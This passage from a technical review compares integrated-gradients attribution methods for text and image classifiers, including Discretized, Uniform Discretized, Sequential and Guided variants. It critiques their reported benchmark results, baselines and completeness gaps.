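|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.950 / −1.222 | 0.248 / 0.310 | 0.275 / 0.237 | 0.344 / 0.229 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | −0.738 / −0.756 | 0.222 / 0.218 | 0.250 / 0.215 | 0.669 / 0.460 |
| SST2, BERT | −0.670 / −0.879 | 0.237 / 0.292 | 0.396 / 0.374 | 0.302 / 0.249 |
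| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.446 / −0.878 | 0.182 / 0.319 | 0.224 / 0.133 | 0.379 / 0.256 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −0.733 / −0.683 | 0.226 / 0.198 | 0.084 / 0.100 | 0.708 / 0.484 |
| IMDB, BERT | −0.641 / −1.152 | 0.107 / 0.221 | 0.295 / 0.240 | 0.333 / 0.287 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.424 / −0.501 | 0.208 / 0.257 | 0.189 / 0.184 | 0.348 / 0.329 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.368 / −0.393 | 0.149 / 0.148 | 0.317 / 0.294 | 0.677 / 0.465 |
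| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.789 / −1.056 | 0.203 / 0.267 | 0.418 / 0.416 | 0.305 / 0.251 |

Some of the improvements are large. For DistilBERT on IMDB, masking the top words from the straight-line path reduces the predicted label's probability to about 64 per cent of its original value, compared with about 42 per cent for GREEDY's top words. These are geometric averages, because the metric averages logarithms.

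Sanyal and Ren's tables show their method beating the straight line on all three metrics in seven of the nine settings, if MAXCOUNT may replace GREEDY where it does better. This is narrower than their claim that the method outperforms the others in eight settings on every metric. On log-odds, GREEDY beats the straight line in eight settings. The two settings where the method doesn't win on all three metrics both use RoBERTa. On IMDB, both searches lose to the straight line on every metric. On Rotten Tomatoes, MAXCOUNT loses on all three, and GREEDY loses on comprehensiveness by 0.001, which hardly matters in practice.

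Choosing the better search after seeing the test scores also makes the method look slightly better than it is. The method wins on all three metrics in six settings when it uses only GREEDY, and in five when it uses only MAXCOUNT.

The comparison also included gradient times input, DeepLIFT and GradShap, a method that averages gradients at randomly sampled points. Discretized Integrated Gradients beat all three and the straight-line path on every metric in only four settings. With BERT, either GradShap or gradient times input had the best sufficiency score on each dataset.

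The advantage also depends on how many words the test masks. For DistilBERT on SST2, the straight line worked about as well as the other method for finding the top 5 per cent of words, and the gap widened as the test masked a larger share. So in a short review, the two methods may well agree on the most important word but differ on the next few.

#### What people made of the explanations

Sanyal and Ren also asked people to compare explanations. They used 50 sentences of 5 to 25 words each for DistilBERT on SST2 and another 50 for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes. For each sentence, annotators saw the model's label and three versions of the text, with words highlighted by the scores from Discretized Integrated Gradients, the straight line and GradShap. They ranked the versions from 1 to 3 by how well the highlights justified the label.

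Discretized Integrated Gradients had a significantly better average rank than the straight line in both settings, with p-values below 0.001 on SST2 and below 0.0001 on Rotten Tomatoes. This supports the claim that its highlights are plausible, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because annotators can't see which words the model relied on. Sanyal and Ren nevertheless describe the result as showing that the explanations are trustworthy. The study also left out RoBERTa, the model on which the method had done worst. Sanyal and Ren print ten example sentences, and they judge the new method's highlights more plausible in seven and the straight line's more plausible in three.

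### Whether closeness explains the improvement

If nodes near real words give better gradients, then a lower word-approximation error should go with a lower log-odds score, and the correlation between them should be positive. Sanyal and Ren report these values:

| Model | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| DistilBERT | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| RoBERTa | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.68 |

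The average is 0.32. Each correlation is computed from only three points (the straight line, GREEDY and MAXCOUNT), so a value near 1 or below 0 can easily arise by chance. The value for RoBERTa on SST2 also appears to be a mistake, because the scores in the main table give about 0.72, which would raise the average to 0.40. Sanyal and Ren call the relationship weak and decline to draw a causal conclusion.

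Comparing GREEDY with MAXCOUNT is more informative, because both build their paths in the same way. MAXCOUNT has the lower word-approximation error in all nine settings but the better log-odds score in only two. With BERT on SST2, for example, its error is 0.173 against GREEDY's 0.249, but its log-odds score is worse, at −0.777 against −0.879.

Varying the number of neighbours gives another test. For DistilBERT on SST2, MAXCOUNT had an error of 0.227 and a log-odds score of −1.259 with 500 neighbours. With 30 neighbours, the error rose to 0.310, most of the way back to the straight line's 0.344, but log-odds was almost unchanged at −1.263. In this setting, the improvement in ranking remained even after most of the extra closeness to real words was lost.

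Sanyal and Ren also replaced their searches with random choices. One variant draws its anchor from the entire vocabulary and the other from the current word's neighbours. The table gives log-odds for DistilBERT, averaged over five runs for the random variants.

| Path | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.446 | −0.424 |
| Random anchor from the vocabulary | −0.834 | −0.474 |
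| Random anchor from the neighbours | −0.854 | −0.460 |
| Better of GREEDY and MAXCOUNT | −0.878 | −0.501 |

Using a random word from the whole vocabulary as the anchor achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement on IMDB and 65 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes. Sanyal and Ren conclude from this variant that keeping nodes close to words helps. But they report no word-approximation error for it, and a random anchor may need adjusting in so many coordinates that the resulting node is no longer near it. The experiment shows that most of the benefit doesn't require a careful search for anchors. Leaving the straight line, or spacing the nodes unevenly, could account for part of it. Restricting the random choice to neighbours helped slightly on IMDB and hurt slightly on Rotten Tomatoes.

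### Why more nodes made the gap larger

Adding nodes reduces the completeness gap on the straight line, but the gap grew when Sanyal and Ren ran MAXCOUNT with more nodes on DistilBERT and SST2.

| Nodes | Gap, straight line | Gap, MAXCOUNT | Log-odds, straight line | Log-odds, MAXCOUNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% | −0.984 | −1.252 |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.950 | −1.259 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% | −0.933 | −1.258 |
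| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% | −0.940 | −1.242 |

A larger m changes the path, because the search picks more anchors and each correction becomes smaller. Sanyal and Ren suggest that the new paths are longer and therefore harder to approximate. If the paths are monotone, this can be only part of the reason. Each coordinate then travels the distance between its two end values, however many nodes there are, so the path can bend more but the total movement summed over coordinates is fixed.

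The algorithm's final step offers another explanation. Take a coordinate for which every anchor is out of range. Each node moves it 1/m of the remaining way to the baseline. After the m − 2 nodes between the two ends, the fraction still to cover is

(1 − 1/m)^(m − 2)

This is 43 per cent with 10 nodes, 39 per cent with 30 and 37 per cent with 300. The path covers the remainder in one hop to the padding token, and asking for more nodes barely shortens that hop. On the straight line, every step shrinks as the number of nodes grows.

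In time_interpret's *Source code for tint.attr.discretised_ig*, the path sum starts at the baseline, so the gradient at the padding token is multiplied by this entire hop, while the gradient at the real sentence is multiplied by a step of zero. Extra nodes need not reduce the gap because this hop doesn't shrink, but that doesn't explain why the gap rose almost fivefold. The gap measures only the sum of the errors, so errors of opposite sign may have happened to cancel with 10 nodes.

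Inserting the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring nodes avoids the problem, because it halves every step and leaves the path unchanged. Starting from 30 nodes, Sanyal and Ren inserted midpoints three times:

| Rounds of midpoints | Completeness gap | Word-approximation error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.227 | −1.259 |
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.230 | −1.229 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.232 | −1.184 |
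| 3 | 1.9% | 0.233 | −1.181 |

Each round cut the gap by a quarter to a third. The left rule is expected to halve it, so the steps were probably still too long to capture the model's curvature.

As the sum became more accurate, log-odds got worse, though the word-approximation error hardly rose. By the third round, the method had lost about a quarter of its lead over the straight line. Sanyal and Ren doubt that the smaller gap caused this. But the path did not change between rounds, so the lost part of the lead came from the coarse sum rather than the path's exact integral.

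### Tying the anchors to the straight line

In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) mainly try to correct the uneven spacing of anchors in the 2021 algorithm. Each anchor in that algorithm depends on the one before it, so nothing controls how quickly the path approaches the baseline. Their version first marks equally spaced points on the straight line. It then finds the words nearest each point, picks an anchor with GREEDY or MAXCOUNT, and adjusts the anchor's coordinates as before.

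For w = (1, 0.8) and w' = (0, 0), four equal steps put the marks at (0.75, 0.6), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.2). Each anchor comes from the neighbourhood of its own mark, so a poor choice at the first mark doesn't shift the next search. The adjustment is still necessary, because the anchor near the second mark may have a larger value in some coordinate than the node before it.

Sinha Roy and Kundu also object that the older method's nodes can lie far from both the word and the baseline. This is true of the anchors but overstated for the adjusted nodes, because a monotone path stays inside the box with w and w' at opposite corners. No point in that box is farther from the midpoint between w and w' than half the distance between them. With hundreds of coordinates, though, the box still leaves plenty of room for detours.

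#### A new baseline as well

The 2024 method also starts from the mask token instead of padding. Sinha Roy and Kundu compared sequences made entirely of one token or the other to see which gives an output nearer zero. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding; with 100 tokens, it was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. The difference was small for very short inputs, with outputs of 1.36 for a single mask and 1.40 for a single padding token. They suggest that training may alter the padding embedding, whereas it teaches the model to treat a mask as a missing word that could be anything.

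Finally, they divide each word's score by the length of the vector of scores. This doesn't change the ranking, but the divided scores no longer add up to F(x) − F(x'), so the claim of completeness applies only to the scores before division.

#### Results and their limits

Sinha Roy and Kundu tested BERT and DistilBERT on the same three sentiment datasets, with 1,821 sentences from SST2, about 650 reviews from IMDB and 1,066 from Rotten Tomatoes. All their experiments used one round of midpoints. The table gives log-odds and the median completeness gap.

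| Dataset and model | Log-odds, straight line | Log-odds, Discretized | Log-odds, Uniform Discretized | Gap, Discretized | Gap, Uniform Discretized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.229 | −1.653 | 33% | 25% |
| SST2, BERT | −0.670 | −0.835 | −1.024 | 44% | 26% |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.569 | −0.566 | −0.966 | 30% | 20% |
| IMDB, BERT | −0.598 | −0.739 | −1.082 | 110% | 15% |
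| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.424 | −0.482 | −0.531 | 35% | 31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.935 | −0.912 | −1.073 | 72% | 26% |

In all six settings, the new method had the best log-odds and beat the straight line on comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency was better in four settings and slightly worse on Rotten Tomatoes with both models (0.191 against 0.190 with DistilBERT, and 0.409 against 0.401 with BERT).

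They also applied it to question answering, with a BERT model tuned on SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a span of a given passage. The model picks the first and last tokens of the span, so each choice gets its own attributions. On 950 questions, with the top 50 per cent of tokens masked, the improvements over the straight line were small. For the first token, comprehensiveness rose from 0.732 to 0.742, and sufficiency fell from 0.472 to 0.446. The original discretized method did worse than the straight line on both metrics for both tokens.

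In these tests, it also did worse than the straight line on all three metrics with BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, although Sanyal and Ren had found it better on all three in the same setting. With DistilBERT on IMDB, its large lead on log-odds disappeared. The two teams used different samples, and Sinha Roy and Kundu added midpoints, so neither result refutes the other, but the size of the advantage clearly varies with such details.

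The gaps are also hard to reconcile. For DistilBERT on SST2 with one round of midpoints, both papers report log-odds of −1.229 for the original method, but Sanyal and Ren give an average gap of 3.7 per cent and Sinha Roy and Kundu a median of 33 per cent. They may define the percentage differently. By the 2024 figures, even the improved method's gap is far above the 5 per cent limit that Sanyal and Ren adopted in 2021, so its scores are a poor guide to how much each word contributed, regardless of how well they rank the words.

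It is also unclear how much of the 2024 improvement comes from the path. Sinha Roy and Kundu changed both the path and the baseline, and no experiment tests either change alone. They also don't report the word-approximation error, which a path near real words should reduce. The baseline could matter a great deal, because when Enguehard gave the straight line and the original discretized path the same mask baseline, their ranking reversed.

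With 30 steps each, the 2021 method took twice as long as the straight line, and the 2024 method took six times as long. To compare them at equal running time, Sinha Roy and Kundu ran the straight line with 60 steps, the 2021 method with 30 and their own 2024 method with 10 on Rotten Tomatoes. Theirs still had the best log-odds, at −1.128 against −0.936 and −0.912 for the other two. Its result with 30 steps was worse, at −1.073, so here again a finer path did not produce a better ranking.

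The models in both papers were already small by the standards of their time, and all are encoders. The 2024 tests omit RoBERTa, the encoder on which the original method struggled. For models such as GPT, which have no mask token, Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend a zero vector or padding as the baseline, but they tested neither. Either baseline would remove the part of their method that may account for much of its success, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform on current text generators.

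## Changing one word at a time

Discretized Integrated Gradients changes all the words at once, as the straight-line path does, so Enguehard's objection about the intermediate sentences applies to it too, even when every node is close to a real word.

Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts. For the sentence "not a bad film", a path that keeps close to real words might therefore bring "bad" near "good" before "not" has moved far. Every node is then close to a real word, but together the nodes resemble "not a good film", which has the opposite meaning.

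### A baseline sentence for each word

Enguehard's alternative, Sequential Integrated Gradients, moves one word and keeps all the others at their real values. The baseline for word i is the original sentence with a placeholder in that word's position. For "bad" in the example, the baseline is "not a ___ film". If m is the placeholder's embedding and x^(i) is this baseline sentence, coordinate j of word i gets the score

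A_ij = (x_ij − m_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_ij (x^(i) + α(x − x^(i))) dα

The formula is ordinary integrated gradients with a different baseline for each word. A word's score, A_i, is the sum of its coordinate scores. Enguehard then divides all the word scores by the length of the vector they form, which doesn't change their order.

Enguehard's library time_interpret (imported in Python as tint) loops over the positions in the text and by default uses 50 Gauss-Legendre nodes for each one. At every node it computes the gradient for the whole sentence but keeps only the part for the word being changed.

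### Why the path drops out

Only word i moves along its line, so by completeness its coordinate scores add up to the whole change in output between the baseline sentence and the original. Before normalisation, therefore,

A_i = F(x) − F(x^(i))

Enguehard gives this equation as the method's version of completeness. It also means that a word's exact score is the drop in the output when the placeholder replaces that word. Leave-one-out, a much simpler method, masks each word in turn and ranks the words by this drop, so the two rankings can differ only because of errors in the numerical integration.

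Leave-one-out also takes far less computation. For a sentence of 25 words, the sequential method with 50 steps needs 1,250 gradients, and each gradient takes a forward and a backward run of the model. Leave-one-out needs 26 forward runs, one for the original sentence and one for each masked version.

By the gradient theorem, the equation holds for every path from the placeholder to the word, as long as the other words stay fixed. A curved path can change how a word's score is divided among its coordinates, but not their sum. Enguehard wrote a version that combines the method with Discretized Integrated Gradients, but left it out of the paper's comparison. If this version ranks words differently from the original, the reason must be numerical error, which was large for discretized paths in the tests described earlier.

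By the equation, the exact score depends on only two sentences, the original and the one with a placeholder, so it would be the same if every sentence between them were nonsense. The method's results therefore don't establish Enguehard's conclusion that keeping the interpolated sentences close in meaning to the original is the key to good explanations. Good results could support a narrower claim, that a nearly intact sentence is a better point of comparison than one made entirely of placeholders.

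All this applies only if the software adds up the coordinate scores. *Jacobian Scopes* instead takes the length of the vector of those scores, and that length depends on the path.

### Redundant words and interacting words

Leave-one-out has a weakness that integrated gradients was meant to avoid. In the earlier network 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2), where either input alone keeps the output at 1, the sequential method gives both inputs a score of 0, while the straight-line path gives each 1/2. The same can happen in a review that calls a film "superb" and "wonderful". If either word alone produces a confident positive label, masking the other has almost no effect, and both get scores near zero.

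When words depend on each other, the method can instead give out too much credit. Suppose a classifier assigns these probabilities to the label "negative":

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.90 |
| ___ good | 0.10 |
| not ___ | 0.70 |
| ___ ___ | 0.50 |

The score for "not" is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the score for "good" is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. They add up to 1.00, although restoring both words raises the probability by only 0.40. For two words, the excess is

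F(x_1, x_2) − F(m, x_2) − F(x_1, m) + F(m, m)

which is 0.60 here. This is the interaction between the words: "not" adds 0.80 when "good" is present but only 0.20 when it is masked. Each score measures a word's effect as if it were the last one restored, so both scores include the interaction.

More integration steps can't remove this excess. For BERT on SST2, Enguehard reports a completeness gap of 4.93 with 10 steps and 4.82 with 50, compared with 0.304 for the straight-line path with 50 steps.

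### The symmetry question

Enguehard also claims that the method breaks the symmetry axiom. Enguehard considers a two-word model with F(x_1, x_2) = F(x_2, x_1) and an input where both words are x. The baseline sentence is (m, x) for the first word and (x, m) for the second, where m is the placeholder. Because these baselines differ, Enguehard concludes that the two scores agree only if x is the placeholder.

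However, the two baselines are mirror images, and a symmetric model gives mirror images the same output. The word scores are

A_1 = F(x, x) − F(m, x)

A_2 = F(x, x) − F(x, m)

and F(m, x) = F(x, m), so they are equal. The counterexample therefore fails, and the method preserves symmetry between whole words.

Symmetry can still fail for single coordinates in different words. Suppose the first word has coordinates a and b, the second has c and d, and F = (a + c) × b. Swapping a and c never changes F, so if every coordinate goes from 0 to 1, the axiom requires equal scores for a and c. While the first word moves, b rises from 0 to 1, so the slope in a averages 1/2 and a scores 1/2. While the second word moves, b stays at 1, so the slope in c is 1 and c scores 1.

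So Enguehard's conclusion holds for coordinates, although the argument for it doesn't. Symmetry holds for the word scores that the method reports, but it has little practical effect in a real language model, because the model's output depends on word order and usually changes when two words are swapped.

### Padding against the mask token

Enguehard also replaced the padding baseline with the mask token. Enguehard argues that training never adjusts the padding embedding, so it could lie close to some words and far from others. The mask embedding is trained with the mask replacing randomly chosen words, so it should ideally be about equally close to all words.

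The table compares the two baselines by log-odds, where lower is better. In each group of three, the straight line comes first, Discretized Integrated Gradients second and the sequential method third. The experiments used 50 steps for the straight line and the sequential method, and 30 for Discretized Integrated Gradients.

| Dataset and model | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.954 / −1.222 / −1.993 | −1.96 / −1.69 / −2.02 |
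| SST2, RoBERTa | −0.726 / −0.812 / −1.346 | −1.44 / −0.824 / −1.62 |
| SST2, BERT | −0.658 / −0.879 / −1.30 | −0.981 / −0.777 / −1.19 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | −0.474 / −0.812 / −2.157 | −1.50 / −0.779 / −1.95 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | −0.499 / −0.626 / −0.856 | −1.35 / −0.663 / −1.37 |
| IMDB, BERT | −0.577 / −0.971 / −1.96 | −1.58 / −1.06 / −2.12 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.424 / −0.501 / −0.753 | −0.540 / −0.487 / −0.533 |
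| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | −0.360 / −0.346 / −0.771 | −0.787 / −0.426 / −0.869 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.795 / −1.06 / −1.55 | −1.19 / −1.05 / −1.52 |

Discretized Integrated Gradients beats the straight line in eight of the nine settings when the baseline is padding, but loses in all nine when it is the mask token. Enguehard takes this as evidence against the idea that nodes should be close to real words. At the least, the advantage that Sanyal and Ren reported depended on their choice of baseline.

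The sequential method's lead over the straight line also depends on the baseline. For DistilBERT on SST2, it is 1.04 with padding and only 0.06 with the mask token. Across the three masking metrics and nine settings, the sequential method was the best of six methods in all 27 comparisons with padding and in 23 with the mask token. The straight line won the other four:

- log-odds and comprehensiveness with DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes
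- comprehensiveness with RoBERTa on IMDB (0.441 against 0.404)
- sufficiency with RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes (0.242 against 0.251)

Enguehard describes the sequential method as robust to the choice between the padding and mask tokens. This is plausible because a single placeholder in a real sentence changes the input much less than a whole row of placeholders. But there are exceptions, such as RoBERTa on IMDB, where the method's comprehensiveness was 0.291 with padding and 0.404 with the mask token.

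#### Which token the tests put in place of a word

Leave-one-out has an advantage in tests that remove words the same way it does. Suppose F is the probability of the predicted label and the test replaces only the top-ranked word with the placeholder. Apart from numerical error, the sequential method ranks first the word whose replacement lowers F the most, so no other ranking can get a better log-odds score. This isn't guaranteed when the test replaces several words together, because words can interact, but some advantage probably remains.

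It therefore matters which replacement token the tests used. We can't tell from the metric functions in time_interpret, because the caller can choose the replacement and the default is zeros. Enguehard refers readers to Sanyal and Ren for the metrics' definitions, and their log-odds metric replaces words with padding.

Gradient times input has no baseline, so its ranking should be the same in both sets of experiments. In each pair below, the figure from the padding experiments comes first.

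| Dataset and model | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, BERT | −0.454 / −0.263 | 0.092 / 0.092 | 0.439 / 0.439 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | −0.806 / −0.438 | 0.143 / 0.143 | 0.438 / 0.438 |
| SST2, DistilBERT | −0.402 / −0.412 | 0.112 / 0.112 | 0.375 / 0.375 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.152 / −0.257 | 0.068 / 0.068 | 0.315 / 0.315 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are identical, but log-odds changes. The likely explanation is that the log-odds test replaced words with whichever token served as the baseline, while the other two tests removed words in the same way both times. (With RoBERTa on SST2 and IMDB all three figures change, so something else may have differed there.)

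If so, the two columns of log-odds in the larger table come from different tests, and only comparisons within a column are fair. Comprehensiveness is a safer way to compare the baselines, and its scores are still better with the mask token. For DistilBERT on SST2, switching to the mask token raised comprehensiveness from 0.251 to 0.445 for the straight line, from 0.310 to 0.384 for the discretized path and from 0.466 to 0.473 for the sequential method. The straight line overtook the discretized path on this measure too, so that reversal doesn't depend on the change in the log-odds test.

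#### A classifier for which the mask token was worse

The mask token's advantage may not extend to other tasks. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, explained the output of BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency (a focus on setting and achieving goals). They compared four baselines for the straight-line path (zeros, padding, the mask token and the average word embedding). The mask token had the worst comprehensiveness on all four datasets, and the worst sufficiency when the test kept only a small share of the words. The differences were small but statistically significant.

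The mask token gave the worst rankings, even though it also gave the smallest completeness gap relative to the change in output. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero baseline, partly because its output was closest to zero at most text lengths. Sinha Roy and Kundu had preferred the mask token to padding by the same criterion, so the criterion can favour different tokens for different models.

### Fewer steps, or none

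The sequential method takes longer on longer texts. On a machine with one Nvidia T4 graphics processor, Enguehard needed about an hour per model for SST2 or Rotten Tomatoes. For 2,000 of the longer IMDB reviews, it took about two days with DistilBERT and five with BERT or RoBERTa.

Based on a test with BERT on SST2, Enguehard recommends using fewer steps for long texts. Sentences in SST2 average about 25 words, so 10 steps per word require about 250 gradients per sentence.

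| Method | Gradients per sentence | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 10 steps for each word in the sentence | About 250 | −0.998 | 0.351 | 0.352 |
| Sequential, 10 steps per word | About 250 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 |
| Sequential, 50 steps per word | About 1,250 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 |

With the same amount of computation, the sequential method beat the straight line on all three metrics. It did slightly worse with 10 steps than with 50. The exact scores don't depend on the number of steps, so the difference comes entirely from numerical error, which must have been large enough with 10 steps to change some rankings. Enguehard didn't include leave-one-out in the comparison, though it has no such error and would take less than a tenth of the computation of even the 10-step version.

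Aghababaei and colleagues found no advantage that would justify the extra computing time. They ran the sequential method with a zero baseline on tweets, sentences from film reviews and personal stories about verbal aggression. It took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for the straight line. When they removed the top 20 per cent of words, the sequential method did better only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to ten tokens.

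One would expect that exception from the leave-one-out equation. In a text of five to ten words, the top 20 per cent is one or two words, so the test measures almost the same thing as the method. In a text of 50 words, the test removes ten words together, and their separate effects predict the joint effect less well.

### Text generators without a mask token

For models without a mask token, such as GPT-2, Enguehard recommends padding, but tested only encoders. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) applies the straight-line method to generative models and instead uses the end-of-text token as its baseline, on the grounds that it is neutral and always available. The token may be less neutral in the middle of a sentence, where a model could treat everything before it as part of another document.

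In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) tested the sequential method, among others, on six generative models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The three tasks were completing a known fact (such as the sport that LeBron James plays), finding a related word across a distracting sentence, and continuing a biography from Wikipedia. Their test hides random parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score, and combines softened versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table gives averages over the six models on a logarithmic scale, where a random ranking scores 0 and higher is better.

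| Method | Known facts | Related words | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

The sequential method did worse than the straight line with every model on the first two tasks, and better with five of the six on biographies. (The averages for related words may be slightly off, because the two Gemma models have identical scores for eight of the ten methods tested, which looks like a copying error.)

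Occlusion hides parts of the input and records the change in the model's confidence. Hiding one token at a time is leave-one-out, and the sequential method should give the same ranking if it uses the same placeholder. The large differences in the table must therefore have another cause, such as different placeholders, numerical error or a different way of combining coordinate scores.

It is unclear which placeholder was used. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues describe a baseline of zeros for the straight line, and they ran most of the methods with Inseq, a toolkit for explaining text generators. When JanAthmer asked on GitHub how to set a zero baseline in Inseq, the reply said that Inseq used the token for unknown words and had no option to change this. A later version may have added one. Either way, these results are weak evidence about the sequential method itself, because the choice of placeholder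 could explain much of the gap.

For models such as GPT-2, Enguehard also suggests a variant that keeps the earlier tokens fixed and masks the later ones. If the earlier tokens have their real values, this variant restores the words from left to right, along a staircase path with one leg per word. In the "not good" example, "not" raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.70 and "good" raises it from 0.70 to 0.90, so each scores 0.20. The total is now the correct 0.40, but each word's share depends on the word order. If either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a positive label, whichever comes first gets all the credit.

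Masked diffusion language models do have a mask token. They start from masked positions and fill them in over several steps. At each step, the attribution method in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the prompt tokens scores that add up to the effect of inserting the entire prompt, rather than treating the tokens one at a time. Separate leave-one-out scores generally don't add up to that total.

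If a model has no mask token, a user can compute leave-one-out by simply deleting the word, because the equation needs only the model's outputs with and without the word. The shortened sentence may be ungrammatical or mean something else. Integration still needs a placeholder, because a path can only join two inputs of the same length.

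## Paths chosen to fit the model or the data

Images need no placeholder tokens, and a dimmed photograph is still a photograph. For images, researchers usually criticize the straight line for giving high scores to background pixels that seem unrelated to the label. They have tried to remove this noise with the paths below, testing almost all of them on images.

| Method | What shapes the path | Does the path depend on F? |
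|---|---|---|
| Guided Integrated Gradients (2021) | Features with small gradients move first | Yes |
| IG2 (2024) | The path follows steep gradients | Yes |
| Geodesic Integrated Gradients (2025) | The path avoids steep regions | Yes |
| Salient Manipulation Path (2024) | Features with the largest immediate effect move first | Yes |
| Blur Integrated Gradients (2020) | A blurred image becomes sharp | No |
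| Manifold Integrated Gradients (2024) | The path stays among realistic images | No |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients (2026) | Small gradients and realistic images | Yes |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients (2026) | The strongest patterns in the image appear first | No |

### Moving the least sensitive features first

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces the noise in pixel scores to parts of the straight line where the gradient is large but points away from the line. For one image, the output hardly changed over the last 70 per cent of the line, yet the gradient stayed large. Individual pixels can get large scores there that cancel only when the scores of all pixels are added together.

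Ideally, they would choose the path that minimises

Σ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂x_i (g(t)) × dg_i/dt| dt, summed over all features i

This sum counts every contribution as positive, so contributions of opposite sign can't cancel. Minimising it exactly would require knowing F everywhere, so Guided Integrated Gradients uses a greedy rule instead:

1. Compute the slope of F in every feature that has not yet reached its input value.
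2. Select the features with the smallest absolute slopes (10 per cent of them in the experiments).
3. Move only those features towards their input values, and repeat until all have arrived.

For F = x_1 × x_2 + x_2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the slopes at the baseline are 0 and 1, so x_1 moves first. It scores 0 because x_2 is still 0. Then x_2 moves with a slope of 2 and scores 2. The straight line gives scores of 1/2 and 3/2. The rule moves sensitive features last, so here x_2 gets all the credit for the interaction.

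The path is monotone, but for n features it can be up to √n times as long as the straight line, or up to 100 times as long for 10,000 pixels. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues offer a version that must pass through a chosen number of anchors, equally spaced points on the straight line. The table compares the versions on the image classifier Inception, with scores averaged over a black and a white baseline. Higher is better in both columns.

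| Path | Agreement with objects marked by people | Recovery of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.667 | 0.499 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.738 | 0.516 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.714 | 0.546 |
| Guided, 40 anchors | 0.706 | 0.551 |

Every guided version beats the straight line, but the two tests give different results for anchors. The second test reveals the highest-scoring regions and measures how quickly the model's confidence returns, so it tests faithfulness more directly, and guided paths that stay closer to the straight line do better on it. Anchors mattered even more on 165 retina scans, where agreement with human markings was 0.833 for the straight line, 0.619 for the guided path without anchors and 0.863 for the guided path with 20 anchors.

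Kapishnikov and colleagues also attribute the output along closed loops that go from an image through two random points and back. Reversing a loop flips the sign of every score, so they argue that the correct score for each pixel is 0. The mean squared error on MobileNet was 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ with guided paths and 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ with straight ones. But any method that gives smaller scores overall will do better on this test, whether or not it ranks pixels correctly.

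#### Symmetry on a path made for one function

Kapishnikov and colleagues say that their method preserves symmetry. They see no conflict with the claim that only the straight line does so, because that claim is about using a single path for all functions, while their method chooses a path for each function.

The proof starts at a point where two interchangeable features have equal values. Raising either one slightly has the same effect on the output, so their slopes are equal. The selection rule uses the size of the slope, so it selects both features or neither, which keeps their values equal. Because their values and slopes stay equal along the whole path, the two features get equal scores.

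This works in exact arithmetic, but a small difference between the features can break the tie. For x_1 × x_2, the two features move together along the diagonal and score 1/2 each. If x_1 gets ahead by any amount, its slope, x_2, becomes the smaller of the two, so the rule moves x_1 all the way first. The scores are then close to 0 for x_1 and 1 for x_2. Software that moves a fixed share of the features may have to break such ties.

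#### Following steep gradients instead

IG2 does nearly the opposite of the guided method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) says that IG2 steers its path toward steeper gradients to avoid regions where the output is saturated. The paper compares methods by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. The deletion score measures how much confidence remains as the top-ranked pixels are removed. IG2's results varied widely. With the classifier VGG16 on the photo collection ImageNet, it scored 0.305 against 0.240 for the straight line, but with ResNet18 on photographs of flowers, it scored 0.019 against 0.177. IG2 also used a different starting point, so these differences are not due to the path alone.

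### Shortest paths under the model's own distance

A geodesic is a shortest path between two points under some measure of length. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* takes its measure from the model's Jacobian, the matrix of all its partial derivatives. For a single output this is just the gradient, and a small step δ has the length

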